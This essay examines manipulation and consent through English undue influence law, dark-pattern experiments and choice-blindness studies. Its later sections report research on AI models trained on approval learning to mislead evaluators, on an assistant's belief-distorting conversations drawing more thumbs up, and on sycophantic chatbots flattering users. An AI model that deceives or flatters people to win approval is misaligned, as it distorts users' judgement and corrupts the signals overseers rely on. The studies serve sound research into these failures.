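Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract if one person obtained it by abusing influence over another, even if the person influenced intended to agree. The court asks "how the intention was produced", a phrase that Lord Eldon used in 1807 and Lord Nicholls quoted in the leading modern case, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001).

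A person can claim undue influence even if the transaction did her no harm, though few people go to court over a deal that turned out well. The law is therefore consistent with the view that manipulation can wrong someone while benefiting her.

Undue influence is hard to prove because it usually happens in private, often without any threat or argument that a witness could report. Courts therefore use a presumption. The person who complains must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that he didn't abuse his influence, and if he can't, she will normally win. In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law takes the influence for granted. The transaction must still call for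 an explanation, because Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to suspect undue influence whenever a child gives a parent a Christmas present.

This is a sensible way to treat evidence. It relies on facts such as who managed the person's money and how much she gave away, which stay the same whether or not she says she felt free.

Courts are equally careful about later approval. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior almost all her property. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to take outside advice without the superior's permission. She left in 1879 but didn't ask for her money back until 1885, and the Court of Appeal refused because of the delay. The court counted the years after she left against her, because she could then take advice and chose to do nothing, but it didn't treat her contentment inside the sisterhood as approval.

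### What a solicitor can certify

*Etridge* dealt with eight appeals in which a wife had put up her home, or her share of it, as security for the debts of her husband or his company. In seven, the bank wanted to enforce the security and the wife said that her husband had unduly influenced her. In the eighth, the wife was suing her solicitor. The bank hadn't manipulated anybody, but it stood to benefit if the husband had. Couples would find it hard to borrow against their homes if banks could never rely on a wife's signature, but letting banks always rely on it would give husbands an incentive to get it by any means.

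Under a compromise set by the House of Lords, a bank must take steps to protect a wife whenever she offers to guarantee her husband's debts. If it doesn't, she can escape the guarantee by proving undue influence. The same rule covers husbands, and unmarried couples if the bank knows about the relationship. The bank can protect itself by writing to her directly, asking her to choose a solicitor, and telling her that the purpose is to stop her disputing the documents later. It must also send the solicitor the financial details and disclose any suspicion that her husband has misled her. The solicitor then meets her face to face, without her husband, and must explain at least that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, how much she might owe, and that the decision is hers alone. If she is content, the solicitor writes to the bank to confirm that she has been advised.

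These steps address several of the limits that a manipulator can exploit. A wife who didn't know the size of the overdraft learns it, and one who would find it hard to refuse in front of her husband can do so without him there. But the solicitor certifies only that he has explained the transaction, and Lord Nicholls says that a person may understand it fully and still be acting under someone's undue influence.

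The difference shows up if we treat the solicitor's letter as evidence. Suppose that 95 out of 100 wives whose husbands dealt with them fairly go ahead after the meeting, and that 90 out of 100 do so when their husbands have worn them down. If we initially think the two kinds of husband are equally likely, the letter raises the probability that the husband behaved fairly from 50% to about 51%. The letter is therefore almost no evidence that the wife was free to refuse the risk, though it is good evidence that she understood it.

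Lord Bingham thought the procedure would more or less eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced or overborne her. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence. Lord Nicholls rejected this as intrusive, inconclusive and expensive. The questions would outrage many wives, and solicitors aren't equipped to investigate a marriage. Even the more modest advice is likely to take several chargeable hours, according to The Law Society's *Undue influence*.

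He was also willing to let the husband's solicitor advise the wife, provided there is no conflict of interest. This saves money, and a family solicitor may understand the couple better than a stranger would. But it also weakens the second opinion, because a wife may not say much to a solicitor who is friends with her husband. Counsel for some of the wives called the existing system a charade, in which the advice was often perfunctory and everyone knew it.

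The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) extended the *Etridge* procedure to loans that are partly joint. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had remortgaged their home for £384,000. The bank knew that £39,500 would pay off his car loan and credit card, and believed that the rest was for both of them. The lower courts looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint. The Supreme Court held that the bank should have followed the procedure, because more than a trivial part of the loan was to pay one partner's debts. It preferred a simple rule to a judgement about each couple, partly because lenders usually can't see who will benefit from a loan. This lender couldn't, because the partner had said he wanted to buy a property to let, but used the money to pay his former wife and clear an earlier charge on the home.

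### Does this invite paternalism?

Once we stop taking people's consent at face value, we may be tempted to stop listening to them. A daughter who dislikes her widowed father's new girlfriend can say that he only *thinks* he is happy. If he protests, she can say that a manipulated man would say the same thing, so nothing he does will change her mind. This reasoning lets a critic override any choice she disapproves of, as does inferring that a seller was manipulative because a purchase was foolish.

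She is wrong to treat her father's saying he is happy as evidence of manipulation. If he would say so whether or not he had been manipulated, it isn't evidence either way. She has only the reasons for suspicion she had before, and if these amount to dislike of the girlfriend, they are very weak. The English presumption is a good model here because it requires both a relationship of trust and a transaction that ordinary motives don't readily explain.

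A more serious worry is who gets to decide what someone really wants. Suppose a man who has recently lost the use of his body asks his doctors to switch off his ventilator. He is competent, but an intern thinks the request comes from the trauma and not from the values he has always lived by. *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) distinguishes between protecting what a person himself really values and imposing a standard from outside. The first is easier to justify, but it is crucial whether the patient could recognise the authority of the "true self" that others are acting for. If he could never see himself in the intern's description, the intern has come close to imposing his own values on the patient.

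This is a good reason to distinguish consent as permission from consent as evidence. We can leave a decision with someone without treating her agreement as proof that the influence on her was fair. Under *Etridge*, a solicitor who thinks a wife's guarantee is a mistake should tell her so and explain why, but he can't veto it, and she may sign an unwise document for her own reasons. He should refuse to go on acting only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. The remedy for undue influence also leaves the decision with her, since the transaction stands unless she asks the court to set it aside.

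The drawback is that the law does little for people who are still under someone's influence and don't want to complain. A friend who suspects that the wife is in this position can't fairly demand that she tear up the guarantee, but he can offer to pay for a solicitor who has never met her husband and to look after the children while she goes.

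## What studies find about consent and approval under influence

Researchers can test how much an influence affects people's agreement by keeping a proposal the same and changing only how they present it. If many more people then agree, the presentation accounts for some of their agreement. Researchers have run such experiments on website notices and sales screens. Other studies examine how people later explain a choice or rate the advice they got.

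### Cookie banners

Websites in Europe generally need a visitor's consent to track her, and under EU law that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the consent notices on 680 popular sites in the UK. Only 12.6% of the sites made rejecting everything as easy as accepting everything, and about half had no "reject all" button. Where sites listed the companies that would receive the data, the median list had 315 names.

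The researchers then tested whether such designs affect people's answers. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to the sites they visited. Each person saw eight designs, four times each, with instructions to answer according to their own preferences. People accepted 22 to 23 percentage points more often when the first page of the notice had no "reject all" button. Listing the purposes of the tracking or the companies involved on that page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 percentage points. Answers did not differ between notices that blocked the website and notices that ran along its edge.

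Everyone saw every design, so differences in people's attitudes to privacy can't explain these results. Suppose 50 out of 100 visitors accept when both buttons are there, and 72 accept when the "reject all" button is missing. At least 22 of the 72 consents depend on the button being missing, and the site's owner has no way to tell which ones.

Some of the people who accepted probably didn't mind much, as the owner could argue, since refusing took only an extra click or two. But others complained that the notice "forced them to accept", although they could have refused on the second page. In 93% of cases, people never went past the first page, and those who didn't know they could refuse can't have decided that refusing wasn't worth a click.

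Afterwards the researchers showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. Of the 30 people whose replies appear in the results, 5 agreed or strongly agreed, 11 somewhat agreed, 3 were neutral and 11 disagreed to some extent. Nouwens and colleagues count 25 of them as not matching their ideal, but that includes those who somewhat agreed, so 11 is a safer figure. Even that may overstate the problem, because people can sincerely want more privacy than they would make an effort to get.

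The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and the researchers recruited many of them through a computer science mailing list. But larger experiments had similar results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes field experiments by Christine Utz and colleagues with more than 80,000 users. According to Nouwens and colleagues, acceptance in one of these experiments rose from 0.16% to about 84% when the options were already ticked. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) also used a browser extension to vary the notices people saw. Their preliminary results suggest that people accept all cookies more than half the time even when the design is fair, and that hiding the other options behind an extra click raises acceptance the most.

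Purely visual tricks seem to do less. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Utz and colleagues found highlighted buttons effective, but that two later studies found no effect of colour. One of the later teams suspected that people had got used to the highlighting. The most effective designs therefore hide an option or preselect one, so they depend on people not looking for an alternative.

### A plan that few people wanted

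Cookie notices are a weak test in one respect, since many people don't care about cookies. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested similar designs on an offer that seemed to cost money. More than 1,700 American adults answered questions about privacy and were then offered a data protection and identity theft plan, free at first and with a monthly fee later. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but no one was charged and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

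The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions. In the plain version, people could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen recommended accepting and offered only "other options" as an alternative, and people who wanted to decline then had to say that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added several screens of information that people couldn't skip straight away, followed by a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure. Strahilevitz (2022) gave these results in a presentation for California's privacy regulator:

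| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The second column is fairer to both critics and defenders of the aggressive version, because people who close the survey in annoyance are in effect refusing. On those figures, at least 26 of every 37 acceptances in the aggressive version were caused by the design. The number is higher if the design also put off some people who would otherwise have accepted.

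Two further findings matter more for the judgement criterion than the size of the effect. First, when Luguri and Strahilevitz used manipulative designs, the price of the plan made no detectable difference to how many people accepted it. People who weigh an offer should be less likely to accept it at a higher price, so this is good evidence that the designs got people to agree without considering what they were agreeing to. Second, the aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not, even though it more than doubled the number who accepted. A company that judged its designs by counting complaints would therefore drop only the aggressive version.

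Less educated people were more likely to give in to the mild version. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse worked especially well, while messages urging people to act at once did not work. Like the tactics that worked in cookie notices, the successful ones either left people unaware of something or made refusing tedious.

The experiment doesn't show how many people would have kept the plan. Some may have intended to cancel after the free months, which would have been sensible. We also can't treat the plain version's 11% acceptance rate as the right one, since people can make bad decisions on a well-designed screen. But the plan was the same in all three versions, so its merits can't explain why acceptance nearly quadrupled.

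### Defending choices that people did not make

An influencer may reply that her customers can explain why they agreed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) tested how reliable such explanations are. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

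People noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Even including switches they said afterwards they had suspected, they caught no more than 26%. Switches between faces that looked quite different were no easier to spot. Most people went on to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

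Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident people's explanations were after switches and after real choices. This suggests that a listener can't tell from people's confidence whether they made the choice they are defending. Similarly, a client's fluent account of why he moved his money is weak evidence that he moved it for those reasons.

The result has less dramatic explanations. Participants may have been too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, although Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled this out. They may also have been describing what they liked about the photograph in their hand, which they could do honestly without remembering why they had pointed at it. The choice also had no consequences, and most people would notice a switch in one that mattered, such as which joint a surgeon replaced.

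The same group later got similar results with moral questions. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues gave people a paper survey and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had responded to them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it coherently.

In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick in two experiments on political opinions, with 140 and 232 people. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers. The change was considerably larger if the researchers had asked them to give arguments for those answers.

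These findings cast doubt on two common safeguards. The false opinions lasted at least a week, which is half the 14-day cooling-off period for online purchases. Asking someone to explain a decision that wasn't really hers can commit her to it more firmly. Asking her for the best reason against it would be safer.

The opinions in the 2018 experiments did not reverse completely, and people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking noticed more of the alterations. Most of this work comes from one group in Sweden, and all of it relies on deceiving people about what they said a few minutes earlier, which few salesmen can do. The experiments show that people can sincerely endorse a decision they never made, but they don't show how often this happens outside a laboratory.

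### Approval of advice

Rating advice is harder than explaining a choice, because the people giving the ratings may not know whether the advice was good. This matters because companies use people's ratings to train AI systems. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, is an early demonstration of the problem. The researchers trained language models on a reward that stood in for human approval, and the models became better at convincing people that their answers were right without getting more answers right. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness improved but approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, so people said they were unsure.

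Wen and colleagues worked with paid evaluators and questions that had correct answers, but researchers have since studied people seeking advice about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked. They looked for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with Claude's, or getting them to act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's suspicion that his neighbours were spying on him, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing messages for users to send word for word.

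Such conversations were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. This was true of all three kinds of risk and consistent across subjects.

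The difference also held when people showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or made a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Low ratings were to be expected in these cases, since the researchers had often identified them by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". The contrast still makes sense, because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone convinced that his neighbours are spying on him thinks the assistant helped him find out.

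A thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that a conversation left someone's judgement intact. Suppose 5 in 100 rated conversations are risky, and people approve of 85% of those and 80% of the rest. A thumbs up then raises the chance that a conversation was risky from 5% to about 5.3%. The increase is tiny, but using approval as a defence would require the chance to fall.

These ratings have several limits. People chose whether to give them, and each covered a whole conversation, so a positive rating may have been for a kind word rather than the false belief. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also used another version of Claude to classify the conversations. Its classifications were within one level of those by human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

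Experiments can supply the missing comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. They first gave 11 language models online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided against the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

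In three experiments, 2,405 Americans then read or received either a flattering response or a disapproving one. In the first two, they imagined being the writer of such a post. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who got the disapproving response, those who got the flattering one differed as follows:

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
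|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, response in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, response supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also rated the flattering responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live experiment, they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had talked to.

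In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite, so neither verdict could depend on what had happened in the quarrel. Both chatbots were careless about reasons in Klenk's sense, yet people found the one that agreed with them more trustworthy.

This set-up also limits what we can conclude. Some participants had presumably behaved well in their quarrels, so the flattering chatbot was right about them. Its higher ratings may partly reflect how unpleasant the other chatbot was. The experiments had no neutral comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people tended to take neutral responses as approval. And a person who feels less inclined to apologise hasn't necessarily judged worse, unless she owed an apology. The imagined quarrels are better evidence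 here, since independent readers had judged that the writer was at fault.

In the second experiment, people rated a response lower if they thought an AI had written it, but the response affected their view of the quarrel just as much. A survey that measures people's opinion of an adviser may therefore miss the adviser's effect on them.

Training on approval ratings could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program used in training assistants that predicts which responses people would prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit problematic responses, it still sometimes gave a higher score to the response more likely to distort someone's judgement.

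### What the public counts as consent

The public's idea of consent is quite permissive, which complicates asking the public which influences are acceptable. We might ask them if individuals can be wrong about how an influence affected them, because people who weren't the target have no need to defend their own choices.

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave people more than two dozen short cases in which someone agrees to something because of a lie. The cases covered sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Most respondents said that the deceived person had consented. By this standard, Anne consented to buy the bike even though Bill had lied about its broken brakes, while Mandava and Millum think her consent was invalid. Respondents were less likely to find consent when the lie concerned the basic nature of what the person was agreeing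 to.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found something similar in 2022. People were less likely to accept someone's consent as valid if she lacked the capacity to decide for herself. If she had the capacity but didn't use it, they accepted her consent as readily as if she had used it. The judgement criterion would treat a competent client in the third hour of a meeting differently from the same client at the start, but the public apparently wouldn't, at least when deciding whether he had consented.

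This disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Someone can think that Anne consented and also that Bill cheated her, so a survey about consent is weak evidence of whether people think the influence was fair.

People also underestimate pressure they aren't under. In 2019 Sommers and the psychologist Vanessa Bohns asked 103 people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a researcher to look through in another room. All but three did. Most people in a separate group, who only heard the request described, thought a reasonable person would refuse. The group also overestimated how free people would feel to say no. If the public tolerates a tactic because "anyone could just refuse", it may be overestimating how many people do.

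People's opinions of a method also depend heavily on its purpose. In 2017 David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers asked Americans about nudges such as automatic enrolment, using different policies as examples. Both liberals and conservatives found nudges more acceptable when the examples served their own political aims. This difference largely disappeared when the nudges were described without a political example. Practising policymakers showed the same bias. If a poll finds 80% support for a nudge towards pension saving, that may therefore mostly reflect support for saving.

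Even if everyone accepts a tactic, their acceptance could be a result of the influence. When shops and websites use a tactic everywhere, people come to expect it, and people who expect a tactic tend to object to it less. Their tolerance is then not independent evidence that the tactic is fair.

Public opinion still has some bearing on whether a tactic is legitimate, because people can guard against tactics they expect, as basketball players do with taunts. But this argument holds only if expecting a tactic helps people resist it, which we can measure separately. Customers may well know that sales screens are pushy, yet in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, a mildly pushy screen got more than twice as many people to accept as a screen without pressure tactics.

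A better survey would tell people how a tactic works before asking what they think of it. It could report that 26% of customers bought a plan when a screen made refusing awkward, compared with 11% when it didn't, and that the price hardly mattered to the first group. It could also ask half the respondents about a charity that uses the screen and the other half about a casino that does. If people accepted the screen only from the charity, they would be judging the cause instead of the tactic.
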